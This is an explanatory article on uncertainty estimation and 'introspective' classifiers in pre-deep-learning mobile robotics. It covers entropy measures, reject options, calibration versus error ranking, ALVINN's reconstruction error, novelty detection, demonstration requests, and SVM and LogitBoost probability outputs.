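# Introspective classification in mobile robotics before deep learning

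## Why precision and recall were not enough for robots

In mobile robotics, an introspective classifier is one whose output is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong and certain when it is right. Roboticists at the University of Oxford introduced the term in the early 2010s, shortly before deep neural networks became dominant in robot vision, and tested whether the classifiers then in common use had this property. The term is a metaphor for a statistical relation between a prediction's confidence and its correctness. The classifier does not examine itself, and anyone with labelled data can measure the relation from outside.

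A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Robots of the period relied on classifiers to find drivable ground, road lanes and objects worth a closer look. The input is usually a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers computed from raw sensor data such as a rectangular window of a camera image. For road signs and traffic lights, Grimmett, Paul and colleagues, in *Knowing When We Don’t Know* (2013), used 200 numbers, each measuring how well one small stored image patch matched a particular part of the window. Developers fit the classifier to training data, which are feature vectors labelled with the correct class, and then check it on test data, which are labelled examples not used in the fitting. Most classifiers return a probability for each class, and the usual decision is the most probable class.

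Precision and recall are the standard scores for a classifier's decisions. A detector is a classifier that separates one class of interest from a catch-all background class. Suppose a detector is run on a test set with 1,000 traffic lights and labels 930 image windows as lights, 910 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, is 910/930, or about 0.98. Its recall, the share of the real lights that it found, is 910/1,000, or 0.91.

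Precision and recall are calculated from a classifier's decisions, without regard to its confidence in them. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, the Oxford group's 2016 extension of its work, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues computed both scores by applying a threshold of 0.5 to the probabilities. With that threshold, a real traffic light given a probability of 0.49 and one given 0.0001 each count as one miss. In the 2013 traffic-light test, all five classifiers had precision between 0.96 and 0.98 and recall between 0.91 and 0.93, so these scores gave little reason to choose one over another.

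Precision and recall are also averages over a test set, whereas a car has to act on the current window. Bailey, Everson and colleagues (2004), in *Representing classifier confidence in the safety critical domain*, had made this point about software that predicts whether trauma patients will survive. If a classifier returns only a class, the best its users can do is assume the test set's error rate for every prediction.

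Even that assumption holds only if the test set resembles what the robot sees later. The usual formal requirement is that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning each is drawn separately from one unchanging source. A robot that keeps moving violates this requirement. The same parked car looks different in rain or at dusk, a familiar object appears from a new angle, and eventually the camera sees something from an unseen class, one absent from training. This is a particular problem for detectors, because the background class of a traffic light detector, for example, has to represent everything in the world that is not a traffic light.

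Grimmett and colleagues granted that collecting more training data helps somewhat, but they expected the world to be varied enough that even the most thoroughly trained classifier would fail over a long enough deployment. They did not test this prediction, but roboticists still start from it. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, treated inputs unlike the training data as a threat to every learned part of a robot, and the survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) assumes that robots in the open world will eventually meet such inputs.

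### Introspective capacity and the missed light

If some errors are unavoidable, it matters how confident the classifier is when it makes them. Grimmett and colleagues defined introspective capacity as "the ability to mitigate potentially overconfident classifications" by assessing how qualified the system is to judge the input at hand. In practical terms, they preferred a classifier that is uncertain when it errs and certain when it is correct to one that is equally confident in both cases. These two statements are not quite equivalent, because the first concerns how an input relates to the classifier's training and the second concerns how confidence relates to correctness. They bet that a classifier that took the first relation into account would be less confident when it was wrong.

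In the opening example, five detectors examined an image window containing a traffic light, and all five labelled it background. Precision and recall would count these as five identical errors, even though the detectors differed in confidence. Two support vector machines and a boosting classifier, which each commit to one way of separating the classes, gave that label with high confidence. Two Gaussian process classifiers, which average over many possible ways of separating the classes, gave it with considerable uncertainty, which would have given a car using either of them a reason to look again.

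To compare such outputs the authors needed one scale of uncertainty for every classifier. They chose normalised entropy. For *c* classes with predicted probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_c, it is

$$H_N = -\sum_{i=1}^{c} p_i \log_c p_i$$

The logarithm's base is the number of classes, so normalised entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when all classes are equally likely. With two classes and a probability of 0.6 for the likelier one, it is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or about 0.97. With a probability of 0.956, it is about 0.26. The scale is far from linear, so normalised entropy should not be read as an error rate. A prediction made with probability 0.8 has a normalised entropy of 0.72, although its stated chance of being wrong is only 0.2.

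A simpler candidate for measuring uncertainty was one minus the gap between the two highest class probabilities. With two classes, it ranks predictions in the same order as entropy. With three, it can mislead. It gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 a score of 1, about the same as an almost even three-way split, whereas normalised entropy gives the two-way split 0.63 and the three-way split nearly 1. The Oxford experiments used two classes throughout, so either measure would probably have given much the same results.

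### What a false probability costs

Uncertainty is useful to a robot only if the robot can do something other than act on its best guess. It can instead defer, which means asking a person, looking again or stopping. The simplest rule is to defer whenever uncertainty exceeds a set limit. Bailey and colleagues illustrated this with a reject region of probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, which corresponds to a normalised entropy above 0.97. A lower limit on entropy lets fewer mistakes through, but it also reduces coverage, the share of predictions the system accepts. A robot that deferred on every prediction would make no classification errors, but it would never act on a prediction either. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between the reject rate and the error rate.

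Such a limit treats both kinds of mistake alike, which is wrong for a car. Classical decision theory handles unequal costs by multiplying the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the lowest total. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) stresses that it can therefore be right to act as if the less probable class were true. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

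Suppose that missing a traffic light carries a penalty of 1,000, a needless check carries a penalty of 1, and correct actions carry none. If *p* is the probability that the window contains a light, driving on has an expected penalty of 1,000*p* and checking has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*. The two are equal at *p* = 1/1,001, so the car should check whenever *p* exceeds about 0.001.

Suppose two detectors examine a window that contains a light. The first gives the light a probability of 0.05. The expected loss is then 50 for driving on and 0.95 for checking, so the car checks. The second gives it a probability of 0.0005. The expected loss is then 0.5 for driving on and almost 1 for checking, so the car drives through the light. Both detectors would have labelled the window as background at the usual threshold of 0.5. A simple entropy limit might not have made the car check even with the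 first detector, since a probability of 0.05 has a normalised entropy of only 0.29.

Grimmett and colleagues argued in 2016 that raising the penalty for a miss cannot fix the second detector, because penalties only weight the probabilities, and unreliable probabilities will still lead to poor decisions. The car with the second detector would check this window only if the penalty for a miss were set above 1,999. A light scored at 0.0001 would need a penalty of nearly 10,000, at which point the car would also stop for many blank walls.

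The example is more realistic than its tiny numbers suggest. A later correction to the 2016 paper reports that its support vector machines had never returned a probability between a point below one millionth and 0.0025, a gap that includes the threshold of 0.001. Some windows that belonged in the gap had received probabilities near zero instead, which made serious misses look more confident than they should have been. The correction also concludes that, once this fault was removed, the remaining differences between the real classifiers were too small to affect decisions consistently. This weakens the practical case for preferring one of these classifiers over another, but it doesn't change the example's arithmetic.

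### Calibration and error ranking

Misclassification costs can sometimes guide decisions even when a classifier's probabilities are wrong. Elkan noted that naive Bayes, a simple kind of classifier, tends to give probabilities far too close to 0 or 1 but usually ranks examples correctly. He recommended finding a new threshold for such classifiers by experiment. If every light scores above every blank wall, a threshold between them separates the two, even if the scores are wrong as probabilities.

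A classifier's probabilities can be poorly calibrated, or they can rank errors poorly. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the observed frequency of being right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the exact condition: for every value of *t*, a fraction *t* of the predictions made with confidence *t* must be correct. Error ranking is how well a score gives wrong predictions higher uncertainty than right ones, whatever its scale.

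A detector that is right on 80 of 100 windows and assigns all 100 a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated on those windows, but its scores are useless for ranking because they do not distinguish the 20 errors from the correct answers. A second detector is also right on 80 windows, and assigns 0.99 to those and 0.98 to the 20 it gets wrong. It is very poorly calibrated, but rejecting every answer with a confidence below 0.985 removes all of its errors.

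Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, treat calibration and ranking as independent requirements. A developer who wants to defer on the least certain fifth of predictions can set the threshold on a validation set, a further batch of labelled data, and needs only the ranking to be good. Recalibrating the scores afterwards may change nothing, because Rabanser and Papernot show that any rescaling that preserves their order leaves the same predictions accepted at a given coverage. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) gives a toy example in which a second model compresses the first one's confidences into the range from 0.9 to 1. The two models have different calibration errors but separate right from wrong predictions equally well. In work on language models, *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise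 warns against reading a score that ranks errors usefully as a literal probability of being correct.

The traffic-light rule, by contrast, compares the probability itself with 1/1,001, so it depends on calibration. Elkan's remedy avoids this dependence by choosing the threshold from data, but the data must then resemble what the robot will meet. Rabanser and Papernot note that calibration and ranking both typically degrade when the inputs change. If an unfamiliar traffic light scores below thousands of blank walls, any threshold low enough to detect it will also classify those walls as traffic lights.

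Grimmett and colleagues used "introspection" in two senses, ranking and calibration. In one passage of their 2016 discussion, they wrote that a very introspective classifier has a strong correlation between confidence and correctness, which is mostly a matter of ranking. In another, they wrote that predictions with "an uncertainty of 0.9" (presumably meaning a confidence of 0.9) should be wrong one time in ten, which is a calibration condition. They acknowledged that perfect introspection was hard to define formally.

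### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A classifier may also be uncertain for different reasons. A distant red glow may be a traffic light or the tail light of a van, and the training data contain plenty of both. This input is ambiguous because it resembles more than one known class. A detector trained only on stop signs and signs prohibiting lorries may instead encounter a roadworks sign. It should then be uncertain because the input is unlike anything in its training data.

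Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace ambiguity and unfamiliar inputs to different causes. Ambiguity arises where classes overlap in the chosen features, or where the type of model is too simple to represent the true boundary between them, and more training data of the same kind will not remove it. Unfamiliar inputs come from gaps in the training set, broken sensors, deliberate attempts to fool the classifier or gradual change in the world. A separate filter that compares each input with the training data can catch unfamiliar inputs before the classifier runs, but ambiguity usually has to be detected from the classifier's output.

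A two-class probability does not distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. The probabilities of the known classes must sum to one, which leaves no room for "neither", so a value near 0.5 may mean that the input is hard to assign to either class or that it is unlike anything the detector was trained on. The remedies may well differ. Driving closer could settle whether a glow is a tail light, but it will not help the detector identify a roadworks sign if it has no class for one.

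The Oxford definition leans towards unfamiliarity because it refers to how qualified a classifier is given its training. Bailey and colleagues had made a similar point in 2004, writing that safety-critical systems should be equivocal about inputs far from the training data. But Grimmett and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee that a new class would lie far from the old ones by the classifier's measure of similarity. Of the unseen signs in their tests, the 70 km/h speed limit drew the most confident answers. They thought this was probably because it looks so much like the sign prohibiting lorries.

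## Reliability estimates in robots before 2012

Roboticists were estimating the reliability of learned systems about twenty years before the Oxford group applied the word "introspection" to classifiers. Most of the early methods measured how unfamiliar an input was, by testing how well a network could reproduce it or how closely it resembled data the robot already had. Few used the classifier's own confidence.

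### Reconstruction error in ALVINN

In the early 1990s ALVINN, a neural network developed at Carnegie Mellon University, steered a test vehicle called Navlab from camera images. Each network learned from one kind of road and could steer badly on another. Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992) proposed a way to detect this while the vehicle was moving.

ALVINN's input was an image of 30 rows and 32 columns, or 960 numbers. The network used these to compute the values of a small layer of hidden units, then used those values to compute 30 outputs representing steering directions. Because the hidden units were far too few to store a whole image, training led them to encode features that recurred on the training road, such as the position and orientation of its edges and lane markings.

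Pomerleau added 960 further outputs and trained the network to reproduce the input image on them while it also learned to steer. (A network that learns to reproduce its input is called an autoencoder.) A person drove a quarter to half a mile in about three minutes, which supplied several hundred training images. On a new road, the network then produced a steering direction and a reconstructed image together. Pomerleau estimated the reliability of the steering from the correlation between the input image *I* and the reconstruction *R*:

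$$\rho(I,R) = \frac{\overline{IR} - \bar{I}\,\bar{R}}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R}$$

The bars denote averages over the pixels, and σ denotes the standard deviation of an image's pixel values. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. A reconstruction of 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 has the right pattern with less contrast, so its correlation is 1 and its error is 0. A reconstruction of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 has the right contrast but the wrong pattern, so its correlation is 0 and its error is 1. Pomerleau chose correlation because it is unaffected by overall brightness and contrast, which can vary even on a familiar road.

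The main test was a quarter-mile drive that began on a one-lane path, passed an intersection and continued on a two-lane street. Pomerleau measured steering error as the difference between the curve the network chose and the one a person chose. Steering error and reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92 along the route, a strong result but from a single drive. Both errors were higher on the unfamiliar two-lane street, and that difference alone can produce a high correlation even if reconstruction error is a poor guide to steering error among images from the same road.

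The vehicle slowed down when reconstruction error rose. When its map showed an intersection ahead, a sharp rise in error helped it detect that it had arrived. Pomerleau also ran networks trained for one-lane and two-lane roads in parallel. Each had low reconstruction error on images of its own road type and high error on images of the other. Navlab always steered with the network that reconstructed the current image best, which allowed it to drive on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

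Other methods of the time for combining networks learned relative weights for them. Relative weights have the same weakness as class probabilities that must sum to one, since some network always ranks highest. Reconstruction error is absolute, so it can be high for every network at once, indicating that none is suited to driving the vehicle.

The method works only if the network cannot reproduce arbitrary images. Pomerleau attributed its success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training situations. A larger network with more varied training might reconstruct an unfamiliar road well and still steer off it. *Reliability Estimation for Neural Network Based Autonomous Driving* (Pomerleau, 1994) still limited the method to a restricted class of networks. Reproducing the image could also use up hidden units on details irrelevant to steering, although Pomerleau had not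 seen this cause harm.

Reconstruction error is also a poor measure of ambiguity. One image that ALVINN reconstructed badly showed a fork in the road, where two steering directions may be equally good, but the error was high because the training drive contained no forks. A network trained on many forks might reconstruct one accurately and still have no better basis for choosing a branch.

### Finding data that the robot lacks

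Some roboticists measured how unfamiliar an input was mainly to choose which data to label for training. Off-road robots record far more images than people can label, and most show the same grass or road. Dima, Hebert and Stentz (2004), in *Enabling Learning From Large Datasets*, picked out "interesting" scenes by estimating how densely the data already covered each kind of appearance.

Dima (2006), in *Active Learning for Outdoor Perception*, set out the procedure in detail. The program divides images into small patches and computes a feature vector for each. If *x*₁ to *x*_N are the patches it has already selected for labelling, the estimated density at a new patch *x* is

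$$p_S(x) = \frac{1}{N\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\lambda(x, x_i)$$

Here *K* is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and λ controls how quickly the similarity falls with distance. The program selects the patch with the lowest density, adds it to the selected set and repeats the calculation. Once the set contains a few patches of grass, further grass has a high density, so the program skips it. The procedure needs no labels. Because a person labels a whole image at a time, Dima scored each image by averaging over its most unusual patches.

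Random selection did badly on one of Dima's data sets, recorded by an autonomous tractor. Only four images in a random sample of more than thirty contained obstacles of interest. A classifier trained on ten random images completely missed a black cart because those images contained no textureless black obstacles. The density method selected a much higher proportion of images with obstacles, and the classifier came close to its best performance after 10 to 15 images. In the 2004 experiments, labelling a few selected images gave results comparable to labelling hundreds.

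These gains depend on ordinary terrain looking fairly uniform and obstacles looking unusual. Unusual data can also be worthless. Dima discussed Pelleg and Moore's search of telescope images, in which 99% of the anomalies were imaging artefacts. Density is also hard to estimate from long feature vectors, and Dima found even five or six dimensions challenging. Dima therefore compressed the features first, which risked discarding whatever made an obstacle unusual.

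The obvious alternative was to label the examples a classifier was least certain about. Dima warned that this can work poorly if the classifier underestimates its uncertainty, and noted that a committee of classifiers avoids the problem. The Oxford group later argued similarly for averaging over many possible classifiers.

Paul and Newman's *Self Help* (2011), from Oxford, is about place recognition. Their robot used FAB-MAP, a program that decides whether a camera image shows a place the robot has already visited. Brick walls and foliage look alike everywhere, so FAB-MAP also compares each image with a sample set of typical scenes before it declares a match. The program performs worse if the sample set does not represent the robot's surroundings. Paul and Newman wanted the robot to find and fill the gaps in this set.

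They described each image by its "visual words", small image patterns drawn from a vocabulary of about 11,000. A statistical model grouped words that tend to occur together, such as those found on trees, into 50 topics. From the topics in a sample image *b*, the model could then calculate the probability of the *N* words in a new image *a*. Perplexity converts this probability into a score that does not depend on the number of words:

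$$\text{Perplexity}(a \mid b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\log P(a \mid b)}{N}\right)$$

A model that gives every word the same probability has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, here about 11,000. A lower perplexity means the sample image makes the new image more predictable. The robot scored each new image by its lowest perplexity over all the sample images, since one good match is enough, and looked for new images with high scores.

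In one test, Paul and Newman learned the topics from 564 images of medieval buildings and parkland and applied them to city streets. The street images that the topics explained best showed brick walls and foliage, with perplexities of about 1,200 to 1,300. Those they explained worst showed road signs, cars and modern buildings, with perplexities from about 6,500 to 10,500, the highest of which is little better than guessing words at random.

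In the main experiment, the sample set began with a single random image. Paul and Newman divided a 2 km route into ten sections, and after each section the robot identified its 25 most perplexing images and retrieved similar ones from a collection of 2,800. Over the ten sections, FAB-MAP's maximum precision rose from 58.3% to 65.3%. Paul and Newman did not compare this with adding the same number of images at random. Random additions might have produced part of the gain, because a sample set that started with only one image had a lot of room to improve.

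Paul and Newman called this process introspection. Paul also co-wrote the Oxford group's 2013 paper on introspective classifiers, which used the word for a different kind of assessment. Paul and Newman used perplexity to measure how well a collection of images covered the robot's surroundings, not to estimate the probability that a particular place match was wrong.

### Novelty detection during operation

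Paul and Newman's robot searched for new data after a run, whereas novelty detectors checked sensor readings as the robot moved. *On-line Visual Novelty Detection in Autonomous Mobile Robots* describes the usual approach, which is to learn a model of the normal environment and flag anything that does not fit. Such a detector needs no examples of the abnormalities it should find.

Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro (2000), in *A Real–Time Novelty Detector For A Mobile Robot*, built one for a robot that followed corridor walls at the University of Manchester. Every 10 cm, the robot passed readings from 16 sonar sensors to a grid of 100 artificial neurons. The neuron that best matched the readings became active, and it and its neighbours shifted to match them more closely. Each neuron passed its signal to the output through a connection that weakened with use, in imitation of habituation, the process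 by which animals stop responding to a repeated stimulus. The strength *y* of a connection followed

$$\tau\frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha\,(y_0 - y) - S$$

where *S* is the incoming signal, *y*₀ is the initial strength, and τ and α set the rates of weakening and recovery. With *y*₀ = 1, α = 1.05 and a constant signal of 1, the strength falls towards 1 − 1/1.05, or about 0.05. When the signal stops, the strength recovers. Familiar readings therefore produced a weak output, and readings that had been absent for long enough produced a strong one again. The authors set the rates so that full recovery took about 280 readings.

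The novelty detector's output was high everywhere at first, fell quickly along plain wall and had almost disappeared by the sixth trial. Marsland and colleagues then moved the robot to a similar corridor, where only the doorways produced a strong response, because they were set deeper into the wall. When they trained the detector in an open area instead, it classified much more of the second corridor as novel.

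In the experiments, one crack in the wall produced a stronger response on the third run than on the second, because the sonar readings from such a small feature depended heavily on the robot's exact position. The fixed number of neurons was a more serious limitation. Marsland and colleagues noted that the grid of neurons could fill up and then treat new readings as familiar. They did not test whether novelty predicted mistakes, because the robot's wall-following used separate sensors and had no classifier to check.

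Later work moved from sonar to cameras. In *Incremental PCA*, Vieira Neto and Nehmzow compared a neural network with principal component analysis, a method that summarises data by the directions in which it varies most. The method is closely related to ALVINN's compression. Pomerleau cited a proof that an autoencoder with one layer of linear hidden units learns the same directions.

Outdoor robots had a further difficulty because their feature vectors contained many noisy or redundant measurements, so two inputs could be far apart for reasons unrelated to the task. Sofman, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Anytime Online Novelty Detection for Vehicle Safeguarding*, dealt with this by using the class labels in the training data, which most novelty detectors ignored. Labels can show which differences help distinguish the known classes, but a new kind of object may differ from those classes in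 some other way.

Sofman, Neuman and colleagues (2011), in *Anytime online novelty and change detection for mobile robots*, tested novelty detection on two outdoor robots. They proposed that a robot could avoid novel places or stop and ask a person for help, which are both forms of deferral. They also detected changes by checking whether an input was novel for its location. For example, a parked truck may be familiar in general but new on a track that was clear the day before.

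### Asking for a demonstration

Chernova and Veloso's *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2009) explicitly separated ambiguity from unfamiliarity. Their program learned a task from a teacher's demonstrations, treating each possible action as a class. At every decision, it checked whether the current situation was ambiguous and whether it was unfamiliar. If the situation was neither, the program carried out the action its classifier had chosen. Otherwise, it paused to request a demonstration.

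The check for unfamiliarity measured the distance from the current situation to the nearest training example. Chernova and Veloso set the limit at three times the average distance between neighbouring training examples. The check for ambiguity used the classifier's confidence. To set the confidence limit, the program withheld some labelled examples, found the ones it misclassified and averaged its confidence in those mistakes. It set a separate limit for each decision boundary, because a single limit could be too strict for one pair of actions and too lenient for another.

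They explained the need for both checks with an example in which the training points form a ring around an empty centre. Many classifiers are most confident in the centre, although it is far from every training point. A confidence limit alone would let the robot act there, but the distance check would stop it.

Both checks led the robot to request a demonstration. This makes sense in an unfamiliar situation, where one new example can fill a gap, but is less certain to help in an ambiguous one. If noisy sensors make two situations look identical, or if the teacher has been inconsistent, further demonstrations may reproduce the ambiguity.

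Chernova and Veloso tested the program in a simulated car that had to change lanes to avoid slower traffic. When the teacher chose all the demonstrations, training took 1,300 of them, and the car then spent 2.7% of the test in contact with another vehicle. With a single confidence limit, the program requested demonstrations until it had 1,008, and the car was in contact for 3.8% of the test. With a separate limit for each boundary, it needed 504, and the car was in contact for 1.9% of the test. The comparison does not show how much the distance check contributed.

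The remaining collisions are more informative about introspection than the saving in demonstrations is. The car had stopped asking for help but still made mistakes, so those mistakes had passed both checks. This was likely to happen because the confidence limit was an average over past mistakes, and some of those mistakes usually lie above the average. Chernova and Veloso eliminated the collisions by letting the teacher correct wrong actions after they happened, which brought the total to 703 demonstrations. Corrections alone also eliminated collisions, with 547 demonstrations, but the teacher had to watch continuously and the simulation had to run at less than half speed.

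Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012) made the same distinction in *Active Learning from Demonstration for Robust Autonomous Navigation*. Their method requested demonstrations on concepts that were "either novel or uncertain", and they reported better generalisation with less work for the expert.

### Introspection as monitoring the whole robot

The word introspection already had a broader meaning in robotics. Morris (2007), in *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments*, applied it to robots that explored mines and tunnels. Morris focused on "operational uncertainty", or uncertainty about the robot's own state during a task. Failing hardware, an unexpected disturbance or software built on a false assumption could cause it.

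Morris's system monitored the robot's computational state and treated its operating modes like positions on a map. The robot estimated which mode it was in and planned a route to a better one. Morris reported that the system handled uncertain situations effectively in underground trials, including some at flooded and smoke-filled sites.

A robot can be introspective in Morris's sense and still have a badly overconfident classifier. If every component is running normally, the robot's operating state may not reflect a missed traffic light. A classifier may also give well-founded probabilities while a wheel motor fails. The Oxford definition covers only the classifier, which makes it much easier to test with labelled data.

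### Reconstruction in deep image classifiers

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, returned to Pomerleau's idea for deep neural networks and combined reconstruction with the classifier's own probability. A classifier's probabilities are only meaningful if the image *X* comes from the same source as the training data. If *D* is the event that it does, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid X) \;\geq\; P(\text{correct} \mid X, D)\; P(D \mid X)$$

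The right-hand side is a lower bound because it leaves out correct answers on unfamiliar images. The first factor is the classifier's highest class probability. For the second, an autoencoder whose encoder has the same architecture as the classifier reconstructs the image. The method then compares the reconstruction error with the errors for each class on familiar images that the classifier did not train on.

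If the classifier gives its answer a probability of 0.98 and the image has a probability of 0.10 of being familiar, the score is their product, 0.098. An ambiguous but familiar image might have factors of 0.55 and 0.95, for a score of 0.52. The two factors measure ambiguity and unfamiliarity separately, but multiplying them loses that distinction, since factors of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.54 in either order.

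Pohland and Tomlin calibrated the score by adjusting one number until the average score on familiar images was as close as possible to the classifier's accuracy on them. Matching the average is a much weaker condition than calibration at every score, and it does not test the scores of unfamiliar images.

They tested the method on simulated lunar scenes, German speed-limit signs and images of a park. The unfamiliar images showed a lunar base, a 20 km/h sign and the area around a pavilion, none of which had appeared in training. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen pair of images correctly, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Softmax" is the classifier's highest class probability, and "nearest neighbours" uses distance to the training images, much as Chernova and Veloso's check did.

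| Images | Comparison | Softmax | Nearest neighbours | PaRCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar | Right vs wrong | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Lunar | Right vs unfamiliar | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Speed signs | Right vs wrong | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Speed signs | Right vs unfamiliar | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Park | Right vs wrong | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Park | Right vs unfamiliar | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Reconstruction helped greatly with unfamiliar lunar and park scenes, but it did not improve the ranking of ordinary mistakes, and on the lunar and park images PaRCE ranked them worse than the plain class probability did. PaRCE also had no advantage on the unseen speed sign, probably because a 20 km/h sign has nearly the same shapes and colours as the training signs and so is easy to reconstruct.

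PaRCE did better when Pohland and Tomlin altered the brightness, contrast, noise or other properties of familiar images. They grouped the alterations by how much each reduced the classifier's accuracy. PaRCE scored between 0.83 and 0.87 on the three data sets at separating the mildest group from the most damaging, while softmax scored between 0.57 and 0.80. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.23 on the speed signs, so it usually rated the most damaged images as more familiar than the mildly altered ones. Pomerleau had deliberately made ALVINN's measure insensitive to overall brightness and contrast, which suited a network that could still steer when they changed, but a classifier that fails under such changes needs a measure that responds to them.

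## Confidence from margins and boosting

The support vector machines and the boosting classifier in the Oxford tests each computed a single score for an input, positive for one class and negative for the other, and converted it to a probability. A score near zero is a good sign that the input is ambiguous. The score does not measure familiarity, however, so a score far from zero can mean either that the input is a clear example of its class or that it is unlike anything in the training data.

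### Support vector machines and Platt's sigmoid

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The training examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, determine where it lies. For a new input *x*, the score is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, y_i\, k(x_i, x) + b$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a training example, *y*ᵢ is its class (+1 or −1), *k* is the kernel and *b* is a constant called the bias. Training sets the weight αᵢ to zero for every example that is not a support vector. Each support vector moves the score towards its own class, and moves it further the more similar it is to the new input. The sign of the score gives the predicted class, and its size is proportional to the margin.

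This score is not a probability. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, proposed training the SVM first and then fitting an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to its scores:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(A f(x) + B)}$$

*A* is normally negative, so higher scores give higher probabilities. With *A* = −2 and *B* = 0, a score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 1 gives 0.88 and a score of 2 gives 0.98. A kernel classifier could be trained to produce probabilities directly, but Platt noted that almost every training example would then keep a non-zero weight, which makes predictions slower.

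Grimmett and colleagues fitted the sigmoid on held-out data, because an SVM's scores on its own training examples are usually too favourable. They used the LIBSVM software library, and Lin, Lin and Weng describe its fitting procedure in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*. The procedure chooses the *A* and *B* that make the held-out labels most probable, but it replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. With *N*₊ positive and *N*₋ negative examples, the target is (*N*₊ + 1)/(*N*₊ + 2) for positives and 1/(*N*₋ + 2) for negatives. With 200 of each, these are about 0.995 and 0.005.

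The softened targets stop the sigmoid from becoming infinitely steep when the scores perfectly separate the classes in the held-out data. However, they only constrain it over the range of scores in that data. An input with a much larger score gets a probability much closer to 1, even though no held-out example scored that high.

Extreme scores also caused numerical errors. Lin and colleagues showed that with a score of 1 and *A* = −64, a simple program computes 1 − *p* as exactly zero, when the true value is about 10⁻²⁸. The difference would not matter to a car that checks for traffic lights above a probability of 0.001, but an exact zero would cancel any penalty for a miss, however large. Lin and colleagues avoided the error by rearranging the formula.

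### LogitBoost

Boosting adds up the outputs of many simple classifiers, each trained to correct the ones before it. The simple classifiers are usually small decision trees, which sort inputs by comparing individual features with thresholds. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, introduced LogitBoost, the version in the Oxford tests. Its score and probability are

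$$F(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x), \qquad p(x) = \frac{e^{F(x)}}{e^{F(x)} + e^{-F(x)}}$$

where *f*ₘ is the *m*th tree. The algorithm starts with *F* = 0, so every example has a probability of 0.5. In each round it computes a target *z* and a weight *w* for every training example:

$$z_i = \frac{y_i^* - p(x_i)}{p(x_i)\,(1 - p(x_i))}, \qquad w_i = p(x_i)\,(1 - p(x_i))$$

Here *y*\* is 1 for one class and 0 for the other. The algorithm fits a new tree to the targets by weighted least squares, adds half of the tree's output to the score and recomputes the probabilities.

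Suppose an example belongs to class 1 and every tree matches its target exactly. In the first round the target is 2, which raises the score to 1 and the probability to 0.88. The example is now classified correctly, but its next target is 1.14, which raises the probability to 0.96. A third round raises it to 0.98. Friedman and colleagues remarked that the training criterion keeps driving the probabilities towards 0 and 1 even when no training errors remain. Grimmett and colleagues chose the number of rounds, the tree depth and the learning rate by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Cross-validation can stop boosting early, but LogitBoost was still the most confident of their five classifiers on unseen road signs.

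LogitBoost computes its probabilities from the sum it fitted to the training data. Unlike Platt's method, it has no separate step that compares its scores with held-out labels.

### What small margins are good for

Margins had already proved useful in active learning, in which a program chooses the examples for a person to label. Part of the theory behind this rests on the version space, the set of all boundaries that classify every training example correctly. Tong and Chang (2001), in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning for Image Retrieval*, define it as

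$$V = \{\, w : \|w\| = 1,\; y_i\,(w \cdot \Phi(x_i)) > 0 \text{ for every } i \,\}$$

Φ(*x*) is the input after the transformation implied by the kernel, and each *w* gives the direction of one possible boundary. The set is empty if no such boundary separates the training data, although a small change to the kernel can fix this.

Every new label removes the boundaries that disagree with it. Ideally a program would request the label that halves the version space whatever the answer, since this gives the best worst-case reduction. Computing the halves exactly is impractical. But when all transformed inputs have the same length, as with a radial basis function kernel, the SVM's boundary is the centre of the largest sphere inside the version space. An input close to that boundary therefore cuts the space near its centre, and should roughly halve it unless the space is very lopsided. Tong and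 Koller (2001), in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification*, used the same theory and reported that it significantly reduced the number of labels needed.

Tong and Chang built an image search program on this principle. The user first labelled 20 random images as relevant or irrelevant, then the 20 images closest to the boundary in each later round. After three or four rounds, the program's search accuracy was significantly higher than that of traditional methods. Its final results were the images farthest from the boundary on the relevant side. The version-space argument justifies asking the user to label images with small margins, but not the program's use of a large margin as a sign of confidence.

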